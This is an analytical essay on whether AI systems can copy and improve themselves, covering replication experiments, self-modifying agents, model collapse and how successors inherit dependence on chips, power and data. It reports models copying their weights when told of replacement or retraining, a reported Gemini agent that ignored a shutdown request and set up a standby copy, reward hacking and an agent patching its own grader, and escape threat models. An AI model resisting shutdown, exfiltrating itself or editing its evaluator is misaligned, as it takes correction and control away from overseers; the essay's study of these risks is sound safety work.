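GLM-5.2 and stronger models can complete the simplified test, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to close the rest of the gap soon. If models of up to 30 billion weights keep improving at their historical rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and small weight-based replicators "may be possible soon after". Anthropic measured the rate of improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

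The forecast assumes that a small model with GLM-5.2's overall score would also match its ability to finish a long series of steps without a serious mistake. That is plausible but uncertain, since models with the same overall score can have different strengths. Palisade's results offer some independent support, because Qwen3.6-27B did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B at a task that required the whole copying process to work, though on a powerful data-centre processor rather than a television box.

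The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the test had some of the security steps removed. Even if the forecast is right, a small model would by then have matched GLM-5.2 only on that test, and it would still have to get into devices whose owners had not left them open. It would also still be slow, because a better model of the same size does not make a $55 box compute faster. Improvements in the software that runs models might make it faster, but the forecast does not include them.

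Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". He called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He objected mainly to the alarm around the experiments and did not dispute their measurements. He seems to be right about the present danger, since Anthropic's own figures show that the process is slow and incomplete.

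Whether he is right about the near future depends on how quickly small models improve, which his remark does not address. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried that an AI worm could improvise ways to take over unfamiliar devices. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but warned against treating it as a prediction. She told Geo News that the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

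Three days before Anthropic's post appeared, Sourbut, who worked on RepliBench, had likewise called full escape "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

### Whether models copy themselves unasked

In the Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic experiments, the model's assigned task was replication. The experiments measure whether a system can copy itself, but a system that can might never do so. Even Fudan's "shutdown avoidance" scenario provides little evidence about whether a model is inclined to copy itself, because the researchers had instructed it to do so to avoid being shut down.

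When the Qwen models refused in Palisade's tests, they often gave "unauthorized access" as the reason. Those refusals were about the break-in rather than self-copying, and the models might have copied themselves to a machine that they had permission to use.

Some researchers have tried to measure models' inclination to copy themselves more directly, by giving them a reason to do it without telling them to. Palisade summarises three such studies. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning they were about to be replaced. In the same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus further on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model took its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition.

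In 2025, Zhang, Yu and colleagues gave models access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure. More than half tried to replicate. Starting more systems is a normal way to handle a heavy workload on a cluster, so some of these attempts may have been ordinary administration taken too far rather than efforts to survive. The result still matters for safety because an unwanted copy uses someone's processors, whatever the model's reason for making it.

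All three studies put the model in a situation designed to bring out the behaviour. In Greenblatt's control condition, which lacked that situation, the same model almost never took its weights, which suggests that the setup matters a lot. UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose to 60 per cent. Palisade infers that current systems may not yet have lasting motives to replicate. It expects that this could change as companies train models to pursue long tasks on their own, because an agent that keeps running is more likely to finish.

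A claim from November 2026 points the other way, but it rests on very little evidence. *Gemini 4 Neon Made Server Copies in Two Tests, Developer Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes two tests of Google's Gemini 4 Neon that an anonymous developer reported on X. In one, the model found a farewell note and login details for an unused server, but no task. It reportedly duplicated its set-up on two servers, assigned another model to watch over it, and entered programming contests for money. It reportedly received its first prize money 30 hours after the note.

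In the other test, the developer emailed Gemini from an unfamiliar address, telling it to shut down and delete its work. Gemini did not reply. It looked for evidence of the sender's identity and made a rule to reject stop requests from anyone it could not verify. Within an hour of a second email, a usable copy was running on a Linux server. Gemini had set the copy to take over if the first machine stayed inactive for two hours, which never happened. The developer says the instructions did not tell Gemini to resist shutdown or copy itself.

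If the account is accurate, this is closer to unprompted replication than the tests in which researchers ordered a model to copy itself, but there are good reasons for caution. The developer called the second test "an experiment, not research" and said that nobody had independently reproduced the first. Ignoring a stranger who demands that an agent delete its work is also sensible behaviour that many companies would want from their agents. The copy held login details for Gemini's provider but apparently not the model's weights, so the provider could have stopped both systems by cancelling their access.

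A person could also supply the motive that a model lacks. Outside experts told Live Science that they worried less about an AI system getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. Anyone can download the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests, and the smaller ones run on a processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

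## How self-modification turns copies into successors

When Qwen3.6-27B spread from Canada to India in Palisade's test, every copy had the same weights and scaffold as the one before it. A chain like that produces successors only when something changes the weights or the scaffold. Rewriting the scaffold takes the fewest resources, fine-tuning the weights takes more, and designing and training a new model takes the most.

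### From editing a program to training a model

Rewriting the scaffold means editing an ordinary program. An agent might change its own instructions, add a tool, or alter what it writes in its notes. The edit takes a few calls to a model, and most of the resources go to testing whether it helped. The weights stay the same, so the new agent's model contains the same knowledge as the old one's, although the agent may use it much better.

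Rewriting the scaffold seems to fix only some failures. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) separates process failures, such as getting stuck in a loop, from content failures, which are mistakes in the substance of the work. In both Qwen models tested, repeated rewriting dealt with the process failures but left the content failures in place. Fixing the content failures probably requires training the weights.

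Fine-tuning doesn't change the number or arrangement of a model's weights, and it usually preserves most of what the model learned in its original training. It needs far more hardware than editing a scaffold. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 12-billion-weight model on four processors, while fine-tuning models of 30 and 235 billion weights for an earlier system took 64 to 80 H200s.

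Whether an improvement ends up in the scaffold or the weights affects what a copy inherits. In the four-processor experiment, the model had access to a set of rules during training, and the knowledge in those rules stayed in the scaffold. Tian and colleagues, whose work the same paper cites, moved a scaffold's gains into the weights by fine-tuning a model on its best runs. A copy of the weight file alone would include the improvement in Tian's case but not in the four-processor experiment. *CoTrace* (2026) cites evidence that even a successful run can be a bad example for such fine-tuning, for instance if the agent went round in loops or saw leaked answers.

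A new model can differ from its parent in everything, including size, design and training text. It is by far the most expensive kind of successor, as Hintze's figures for even a very small model show. It would still need the same kinds of chips and power as its parent, and somebody or something would have to decide what counts as better.

These changes can also be ordered by depth. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper on introspection supplied the earlier quine example, call scaffold code the most fundamental layer, below the weights. That makes sense if depth means control, because the scaffold can determine how the system makes its next change. They also distinguish weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks by a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, in which it gets better at improving itself. In their view, no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong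 kind.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI system. Nobody can prove, for example, that a coding agent will do better with an extra search tool, because that depends on how its model uses the tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

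Their system starts with one coding agent, which has a command line and a tool for viewing and editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. Agents with high scores and few children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's record of successes and failures goes to a model, which proposes one new feature.
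3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, producing a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The researchers ran this cycle 80 times on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from open-source software, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were the sort a good engineer might make, such as letting the agent replace a single passage of a file instead of the whole file, or having it attempt a task several times and ask a model to choose the best attempt.

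Picking the best of many agents by their scores on a small set of tasks tends to overstate the winner's ability. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38 per cent, compared with 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench result also comes from a subset, so it may be somewhat high.

Keeping the weaker agents helped. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two children that scored below their parents, at the 4th and 56th cycles. When the researchers kept only the latest working agent, one bad edit made later progress harder. When they had the original agent write every edit, the gains tapered off quickly. That second comparison is the paper's best evidence that the descendants had become better at producing descendants, not only at fixing bugs.

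The underlying models never changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits and also ran the agents on SWE-bench, while OpenAI's o3-mini ran them on Polyglot. The rules for choosing parents and keeping children also stayed fixed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) accordingly treats the agents' code as something the machine can alter, but the model and the benchmark feedback as outside resources. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in fees to the model suppliers.

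### Its successors in 2026

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure for turning a record of failures into a proposal. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put that procedure inside the program that each agent can rewrite. This made little difference on Polyglot but mattered more for predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, where the original system's median score was zero and the new system reached 0.71. Part of that gain came from learning to give answers in the required format. When people rewrote the original system's procedure for the task by hand, it scored 0.59, which was not statistically significantly different from 0.71.

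*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports the highest coding scores. Its system shows an agent its attempts at several tasks together, or another lineage's attempt at a task the agent failed, so that the agent can distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. Changing only the scaffold raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. The same model sometimes copied itself in Palisade's tests, but nobody appears to have combined self-copying and self-modification in one system.

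A high coding score does not show that an agent is good at AI research, which is what a lineage would need to build better successors. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, provides the strongest evidence on that point. The company had spent two years developing a research agent by hand. The researchers had that agent rewrite a simpler one, and kept a rewrite only if the new version did better on data it had not seen.

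Over eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The simpler agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the company's own agent, which scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the company's agent on four benchmarks that were not used to select rewrites. One of these involved a weather-forecasting program, a kind of problem the selection tasks did not include. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites, so seven may have been lucky.

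The term "recursive self-improvement" only partly fits this run, because the human-built agent wrote all seven rewrites and the improved agent did not edit itself. To test whether it could, the researchers had an improved version from partway through the run do the rewriting. After 50 steps, its three runs ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs with the human-built agent. The machine-written agent seemed about as good at making successors as the human-built one, but there is no sign yet that each generation speeds up the next. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and say that a decisive one would be prohibitively expensive.

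Their final agent also contained a patch to a scoring script that had been marking every test case as failed whenever one failed. The researchers describe the patch as a repair, and it seems to have been one. But *CoTrace* notes that self-modifying systems are supposed to work under an evaluator they cannot edit. This agent's code changed how the grading worked, and a less helpful patch could have raised the grade without improving the agent.

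### How much of AI development AI does

None of these experiments changed the models. AI companies build new models, and most of the evidence about how much of that work AI now does comes from the companies themselves.

Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges, but that figure does not show who decided what to build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

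METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gave an independent reason to doubt such estimates when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it, so its doubts about the measurements are not a reason to think the risk is low.

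Claude's results are most impressive when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. This took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000 in computing. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

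The evidence about Claude's judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and had several models suggest the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. The comparison favours the model because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher went wrong. Another Claude also did the judging. The improvement over five months is more informative than the 64 per cent figure itself, but it still covers only a narrow kind of decision.

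OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also published a measure of how much work it hands to agents, expressed in workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measure doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace, since people still decide what needs doing.

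The two companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic counts code and OpenAI describes a type of task. Neither shows AI's share of the whole job of making a model. At Anthropic, people still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. The company says it does not yet have a system that can design and develop its own successor.

How much this remaining human work matters depends on how much it slows everything else. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster and the rest continues at its old pace, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

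1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 80 per cent of the work almost instantly, the whole job goes at most five times faster, because the remaining fifth takes as long as before. If people keep only 5 per cent, the limit is 20 times. So research could speed up greatly while humans still choose every goal, as METR suggests. This calculation doesn't include the wait for processors, which could lower the limit, since an experiment may take days to run however quickly an agent designs it.

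Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from patient trial and error, which Claude does well, and that good judgement may be one more skill that models eventually learn, though it acknowledges that more data and computing power might not produce it. However, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* finds that self-improvement usually levels off. Models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often fail and sometimes get worse. Models trained on earlier models' output can gradually lose the variety in their training text, a problem that a lineage would have to address if it trained each generation mainly on the last one's writing.

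### What copying adds to improvement

A developer who finds a better scaffold can install it on every running instance at once, whereas a person who finds a better way of working has to teach it to colleagues. The instances need not all use the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent on that model. With o3-mini the improvement was smaller, from 23 to 33 per cent, so how much a change helps depends on the model.

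Living things inherit mostly from their parents, but software can also take useful traits from distant relatives. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* does this by showing one lineage how another solved a task. A useful discovery by any member could therefore spread to the whole population, including members already running, but mistakes can spread just as quickly.

Copying also lets a developer try many variants side by side. In Weco's main run, about 7 per cent of the rewrites were improvements worth keeping. If every attempt had that chance independently, ten parallel attempts would produce at least one improvement about half the time:

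1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

With 30 attempts the chance would be about 89 per cent. In practice the odds fell as the agent got better. Two of the seven improvements came in the first six steps, and the other five were spread over the next 79. Each variant also needs a full test, and in Weco's system the tests cost far more than the rewrites. Cheap copying therefore saves time more than money, and it is most helpful to those who can afford to run many tests at once.

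### Selection with and without a breeder

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that their offspring inherit at least some of the differences, and that these differences affect survival or reproduction. Any population that meets these conditions will change over time, whether or not anyone wants it to.

The concern with AI is that selection would favour systems that spread well. Suppose one agent in a thousand has an altered scaffold that lets it leave 10 per cent more running copies each week than the others. If its copies inherit the alteration, the ratio of altered to unaltered agents grows by a factor of 1.1 each week, and altered agents make up half the population after about 73 weeks. The result is the same if the agent has no wish to survive and the scaffold spreads by accident.

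Small experiments show the behaviour this can produce. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) put tiny neural networks into video games and gave them no score to maximise. The longer a network survived, the more chances it had to leave slightly altered copies. In *Pong*, where losing a point meant death, the networks evolved to hold the paddle in a position that made the computer opponent return the ball to the same place indefinitely. In *Space Invaders*, where destroying the last alien ends the game, they left one alien alive and dodged its shots. Both strategies kept the networks alive but did not win the game. Copying was built into the environment, so the networks did not have to develop a way to reproduce.

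Developers still largely decide which AI systems are copied or developed further. Schmidgall and Hays distinguish natural selection from artificial selection, in which a central procedure scores the candidates and decides which ones reproduce. The Darwin Gödel Machine has variation and inheritance, but the number of children an agent gets depends heavily on its score on a benchmark that people chose. Similarly, a company decides which version of a commercial model to release and how many instances to run, so an ability to copy itself would not help a model spread unless it got onto machines outside the company's control.

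This is a good reply for systems that developers control, though breeders often get traits they did not choose. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often their agents reward hacked, which means raising a score without doing what it is supposed to reflect. On tasks not used for selection, the rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent over the run, even though nobody had selected for honesty. This side effect was welcome, but selecting on a grade could also make an unmeasured trait worse.

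The reply is much weaker for open-weight models that anyone can download and alter. But even copies of these models do not currently seem to meet all the conditions. The copies in Palisade's chain were identical, so selection could not favor one over another. Anthropic's experiment in which small models left notes for later ones came closer to meeting the conditions, since the notes varied and helped the instances that received them. But the researchers kept that lineage going, and its members did not compete for places to run.

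A population of AI systems outside anyone's control could meet the conditions for natural selection if its members changed their scaffolds or notes, passed the changes on and lasted long enough for the differences to affect which of them were copied. Variants that needed less from their human makers might then do better than the rest. Until such a population appears, developers decide which AI systems have descendants.

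## What successors need, and why the need is inherited

Natural selection can favour AI systems that need less from people only if such systems arise. Whether they do depends on what a lineage needs at the start and what happens to those needs when a parent builds a successor.

### Origin and dependence

An AI system may no longer need its maker but still need others who had no part in making it. Similarly, an adult may need nothing more from her parents, but she probably needs a grocer. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the company. That person will still need electricity from a utility that contributed nothing to the model.

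A system's origin cannot change, but its dependence can end. A system depends on an input if it cannot produce the input and someone else can withhold it. The test for whether it depends on a particular supplier is what would stop, and when, if that supplier vanished tonight.

What a successor needs depends on what it is doing. Running a model takes continuous power. Copying it also takes a second machine, and building a better successor may take new training data and thousands of processors. A lineage that can no longer improve could therefore still copy itself, and one that can no longer copy itself could still run.

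### Four kinds of dependence

Material dependence is the need for physical things such as chips, electricity, cooling and repairs. A power cut stops a model at once, while a ban on chip sales might do little for years, because installed processors keep working until they wear out. If a lineage can obtain 1,000 new processors a year and each lasts five years, its stock levels off at 5,000. If the supply then ends, the last processor fails about five years later.

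A lineage may also need access to existing machines, which usually means accounts, passwords and money. This computational dependence is probably the easiest to meet from another source. If one cloud company closes an account, another may open one, and an agent that can break into computers may not need an account at all. In Anthropic's test, even cheap television boxes could run a model, though very slowly.

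Informational dependence covers training data, test results and decisions about what to work on. Losing these inputs does not affect copies already running. It would matter only when a parent tried to build a better successor, for instance if nobody was left to judge which of two research results to trust.

The last kind is legal. An AI system normally runs on a server that a person or company owns or rents, with permission from whoever holds the rights to the model. Withdrawing that permission has no physical effect, so it stops a system only if people who control something else the system needs obey the law. For example, a data centre that lost its licence to run a model would probably shut it down, but someone who had stolen the weights would not.

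One supplier often controls several kinds of input. A cloud company that closes an account takes away the processors, electricity and network connection together.

### Closure and the lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed", dig up lunar soil and build copies of itself. A central problem was closure, the extent to which a machine can supply what it needs to reproduce. The group's report, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), divides closure into matter, energy and information. The factory must make and assemble all its parts, generate enough usable power, and direct all the work. If it falls short on any of these, someone outside has to supply the rest or reproduction stops.

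Matter closure is hard because each machine that fills a gap has parts of its own. A factory that cannot make ball bearings needs a bearing machine, which may itself contain something that the factory cannot make. The list of parts comes to an end only if each new part calls, on average, for fewer than one further new part. If that average is k, one missing part leads to

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

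parts in all when k is below 1. At k = 0.9 the total is ten. At k = 1 or more, the list never ends.

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, two engineers cited in the NASA report, gave a reason why the chain of machines needed to make other machines should end. All existing machines together contain a finite number of parts, and many share the same kinds of shaft, motor and wiring, so a finite set of machines can make them all. Human industry as a whole is such a set. But their argument does not show that a small set exists, and the NASA group did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

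The group also calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain the chemical elements in its own machinery. The method is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose 95 per cent of a machine consists of common elements, which the factory can extract in full from 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The other 5 per cent is one rare element, which takes 1,000 kilograms. If the factory processes only 10 kilograms, it gets all of the common elements and a hundredth of the rare one, so its closure is

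0.95 + 0.05 × (10 / 1,000) = 0.9505, or about 95 per cent.

To reach 100 per cent, it has to process a hundred times as much soil.

The group's real figures follow the same pattern. Its own design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine for full closure. A list of 84 elements, based on what American industry consumed, needed 2,984 kilograms. But every list the group tried passed 90 per cent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms. Freitas and Zachary (1981), whose paper came out of the same study, concluded that it might be more economical to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth. These imports, which engineers called "vitamins", would include light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

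The report measures outside supply with the Tukey ratio, which is the mass of external supplies divided by the mass of everything needed for replication. The ratio is useful for planning rocket launches but a poor guide to who holds power. A box of chips might weigh almost nothing compared with the factory, yet whoever controlled the chips could still prevent the next factory from working.

A system with full closure can still draw on its surroundings. A closed lunar factory would gather its own sunlight and soil, and nobody could cut them off. In the group's design for whole factories that copy themselves, each factory would also make the solar equipment to power its replicas. A parent can therefore meet a need of its successors without an outside supplier.

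Information closure is easy to overlook because a process can appear automatic while people still direct it. Freitas and Zachary described a Japanese company's plan for a plant where robots would build other robots "virtually without human intervention", but with 100 people supervising. Four decades later, Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, still described factories where robots build other robots as science fiction, presumably meaning factories without human supervisors.

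For an AI lineage, the pattern of closure is nearly the reverse of the Moon factory's. An agent that copies its weights and scaffold supplies nearly all the information in the copy, but none of the matter or energy. The chips that the lunar designers thought of importing as vitamins make up an AI system's entire hardware. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, another paper on lunar replication, calls near-100 per cent closure in matter, energy and information the most critical issue for self-replication. No AI system comes close to that standard. AI systems can still copy themselves because people have already built and powered a very large number of computers.

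### Ten copies a year

A small gap in closure can limit a large population. Suppose each lunar factory weighs 100 tonnes and can make 96 per cent of its own mass. Each copy then needs 4 tonnes of imported parts. If 40 tonnes arrive from Earth each year, the factories can build

40 / 4 = 10

copies a year. It makes no difference whether there are ten factories or ten thousand, since they all draw on the same 40 tonnes.

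Without the limit on imports, one factory would become 1,024 after ten years if every factory built one copy a year. Freitas and Zachary calculated that factories that cooperated on each new one could reach an output of about a million tonnes a year within a decade. The limit allows only 400 tonnes of imports over ten years, enough for 100 copies.

More generally, if I is the yearly import, m the mass of a factory and c its closure, then

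copies per year ≤ I / ((1 − c) × m).

Raising closure from 96 to 98 per cent doubles the limit to 20 copies a year, and raising it to 99.9 per cent increases the limit to 400. The limit disappears only at full closure. A factory at 99.9 per cent therefore still depends on its supplier, although the supplier would have to restrict supplies much more tightly to hold back growth.

Factories may also need imports for repairs. If each working factory uses half a tonne of imported spares a year, 80 factories use the whole 40 tonnes and none is left to build another. Cutting off the supply would then gradually stop all 80 factories, whereas it would stop only new construction if factories needed no imported spares.

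The supplier's power depends on delivering the parts a little at a time. Vitamins are light, so a customer could try to stockpile them. If Earth sent all 400 tonnes in the first year, the factories could build their 100 copies even if Earth later stopped deliveries.

Processors limit the number of AI copies in a similar way. If each copy needs its own server and ten suitable servers become available each month, at most ten more copies can start that month. The comparison works best when a supplier decides how many servers to release, because copies that find or steal their own might search more of the internet as they multiply, and so find more machines. The supply could then grow with the population until the copies ran out of machines they could take.

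### Learning from earlier models

Training a successor on its parent's output can lose much of what the parent learned, whereas copying the parent's weight file loses nothing. Model collapse is the decline in performance that occurs when each generation of models trains on more and more output from earlier generations. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it typically appears within a few generations if training includes too little fresh real data, and it is inevitable if training includes none.

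*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) compares two ways of training a line of language models. In the fully synthetic case, each model learns only from text the previous model wrote. In the partly synthetic case, that text is mixed with real text. The worst outcome is total collapse, when a model has lost all information about the original text and its writing has little variety.

Part of the reason is that rare things drop out by chance. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 of human text mentions a certain rare disease, and a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor with the disease appearing just as often. The chance that none of them mentions it is

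0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If none does, the successor may never learn of the disease, and then it can't pass the knowledge on. Knowledge can be lost this way in every generation, and nothing restores it.

The same thing happens with a plain bell curve. If each generation estimates the curve from its predecessor's samples, the spread shrinks toward zero until all the samples are the same, as *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes. With the usual maximum-likelihood estimate from n samples, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. Larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it. The expected variance halves about every 69 generations with 100 samples and about every 693 with 1,000.

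Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2024. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), their models gradually lost information about the real data when trained repeatedly on generated data. Each model's output replaced the data before it, but a developer has no obvious reason to throw the human data away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), each new model trained on the original data together with the output of earlier models, and collapse no longer occurred.

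Researchers disagree about whether this solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one study in which test error levelled off under a version of this approach, another that argued that accumulating data only delays collapse, and a third in which collapse persisted even with real data in the mixture. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions, since *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* warns that researchers use "model collapse" in different ways. Keeping human data seems to prevent most of the runaway decline, but it may not preserve the original quality. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on real data.

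The remedies also create different kinds of dependence. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) distinguishes keeping all earlier data from regularly adding new real data. If keeping the old data is enough, a lineage needs one archive of human writing. Once it has the archive, nobody can withhold it, and the lineage depends on human writers only for what they have already written. If the lineage needs new real data in every generation, it still depends on whoever produces or controls that data.

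An archive would also go out of date, so a lineage would need some way to learn about later events. It could get new data from sources other than human writing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tested its edits by running the edited agents on coding tasks. A lineage that can run programs, read instruments or carry out experiments has a source of information other than its own earlier output, although people might own the instruments.

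A model taught by its parent can lose much of the parent's lead over chance in a single generation. Hintze's best-fitting curve flattened out at 41 per cent of that lead. If every generation kept the same share, the third would have about 7 per cent of the original lead (0.41³). The loss occurred because a new model could learn only so much in limited training, which is a separate problem from model collapse. A lineage can avoid both problems by copying the weights and fine-tuning them on good data, which may be why inherited weights are so valuable.

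### The argument for inheritance

Given these kinds of dependence, there is a simple argument that needs pass from parent to successor:

1. The parent needs some input, X.
2. It builds its successor from the designs, tools and supplies it has.
3. Nothing in the building removes the need for X unless someone looks for a substitute and finds one.
4. So, without such a substitute, the successor also needs X.

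The argument almost certainly holds for exact copies, because the same weights take up the same memory and require the same calculations. A copy of GLM-5.2, for example, needs as much memory as the original. Each copy in Palisade's chain still ran on a powerful processor, and copying did not reduce the need for one.

A successor is less certain than an exact copy to inherit its parent's needs, because the parent changes something when it builds the successor. But most changes don't affect those needs. An agent that rewrites its scaffold to search files more efficiently still runs on the same model, in the same data centre, under the same account. A change can also add a need. If the new scaffold sends difficult questions to a paid search service, the successor depends on that service as well as on everything its parent needed.

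The argument shows only that needs persist by default, so there can be exceptions. It also doesn't show that suppliers stay the same, since a successor may inherit its parent's need for processors but get them from someone else.

### Changing the supplier

Suppose a company closes the cloud account that an agent and its successors share. If the successors' need is for an account with that company, it can end as soon as a successor opens an account elsewhere or breaks into a server. If the need is for processors in general, successors that buy or steal them elsewhere still need them, but the company can no longer withhold them.

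Usually, then, the more broadly an input is described, the more likely successors are to inherit the need for it, and the less likely any one supplier is to be able to withhold it. Every AI system needs electricity, but few utilities could cut off a lineage spread over several countries. An inherited need gives a supplier lasting power only when the input is hard to replace and has few suppliers. The most advanced chips may meet both conditions, because few companies can make them. But those companies would have power over future chips, and much less over the millions already installed.

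An account may be worth controlling for a time even if a successor could replace it. Opening another may require an identity check, and until the new account is open, the successor's copies may have nowhere to run.

### Finding a substitute

A parent with internet access can build from more than its makers gave it, because it can download a design, a program or another model. When GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B on small devices, the installed system did not inherit GLM-5.2's need for about a terabyte of memory. The smaller model still needs memory, though less of it, and is less capable.

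Self-modification could remove some needs more easily than others. An agent told to cut its running costs might replace a paid service with a free program, compress its weights or write some of its own test questions, all of which are ordinary software jobs. Making its own chips instead of buying them would take mines, refineries and specialised factories, and the machines in those factories would need parts too. A lineage could become independent in software long before it made any progress on hardware.

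The third step of the argument also has to allow for substitutes that turn up by accident. A random mutation that removed a need could spread without the parent or anyone else looking for it, much as the mutation that ended further mutations spread in some of Hintze's populations.

However, selection doesn't always favour independence. Making an input takes resources that a system could put into reproducing if the input were easy to get from outside. Humans, for example, get some amino acids from food instead of making them. The NASA group similarly preferred importing the last few per cent of a factory to extracting every element on the Moon.

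Whether selection increases or reduces a need probably depends on how reliable the supply is. Suppose one variant relies on a free AI service, while another carries a small model and copies itself 10 per cent more slowly because of the extra data. The variant that relies on the service becomes more common as long as the service keeps working. If the company then blocks all unauthorised users, only the slower variant is left. This makes dependence harder to use as a safeguard, because each time people cut off a supply, they also select for variants that can do without it.

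Selection also acts only on variants that exist. Small changes to a scaffold might produce an agent that uses less memory or fewer accounts, but they can't produce a chip factory.

### A need that moves to the parent

Sometimes a successor needs its parent instead of its human makers, as Hintze's child model needed its parent's text instead of human writing. A parent may also hold the password to the server where its successors run. In the NASA design for whole factories that copy themselves, a parent factory would control its replicas until it had built control systems for them and handed over the work.

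A successor that depends on its parent instead of directly on people isn't necessarily free of people. If the parent needs a power company, the company can cut off the successor's supply by cutting off the parent. But people may find it harder to see that they have this indirect control, and the parent can now also choose to withhold what the successor needs.

The child may need its parent only briefly. Once Hintze's child had finished training, it had its own weights and could have run without its parent, just as a lunar replica could run itself once it had its own control system.

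In *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, Prakash and Mathewson (2020) define a self-sufficient AI system as one that uses no "human computation", meaning human mental work, during development or operation. Nearly every AI system fails this test, because people chose its design or produced its training data. They class systems that combine human and machine intelligence as hybrids. Yet they argue that a hybrid could create a self-sufficient child, since no human would have been directly involved in making it.

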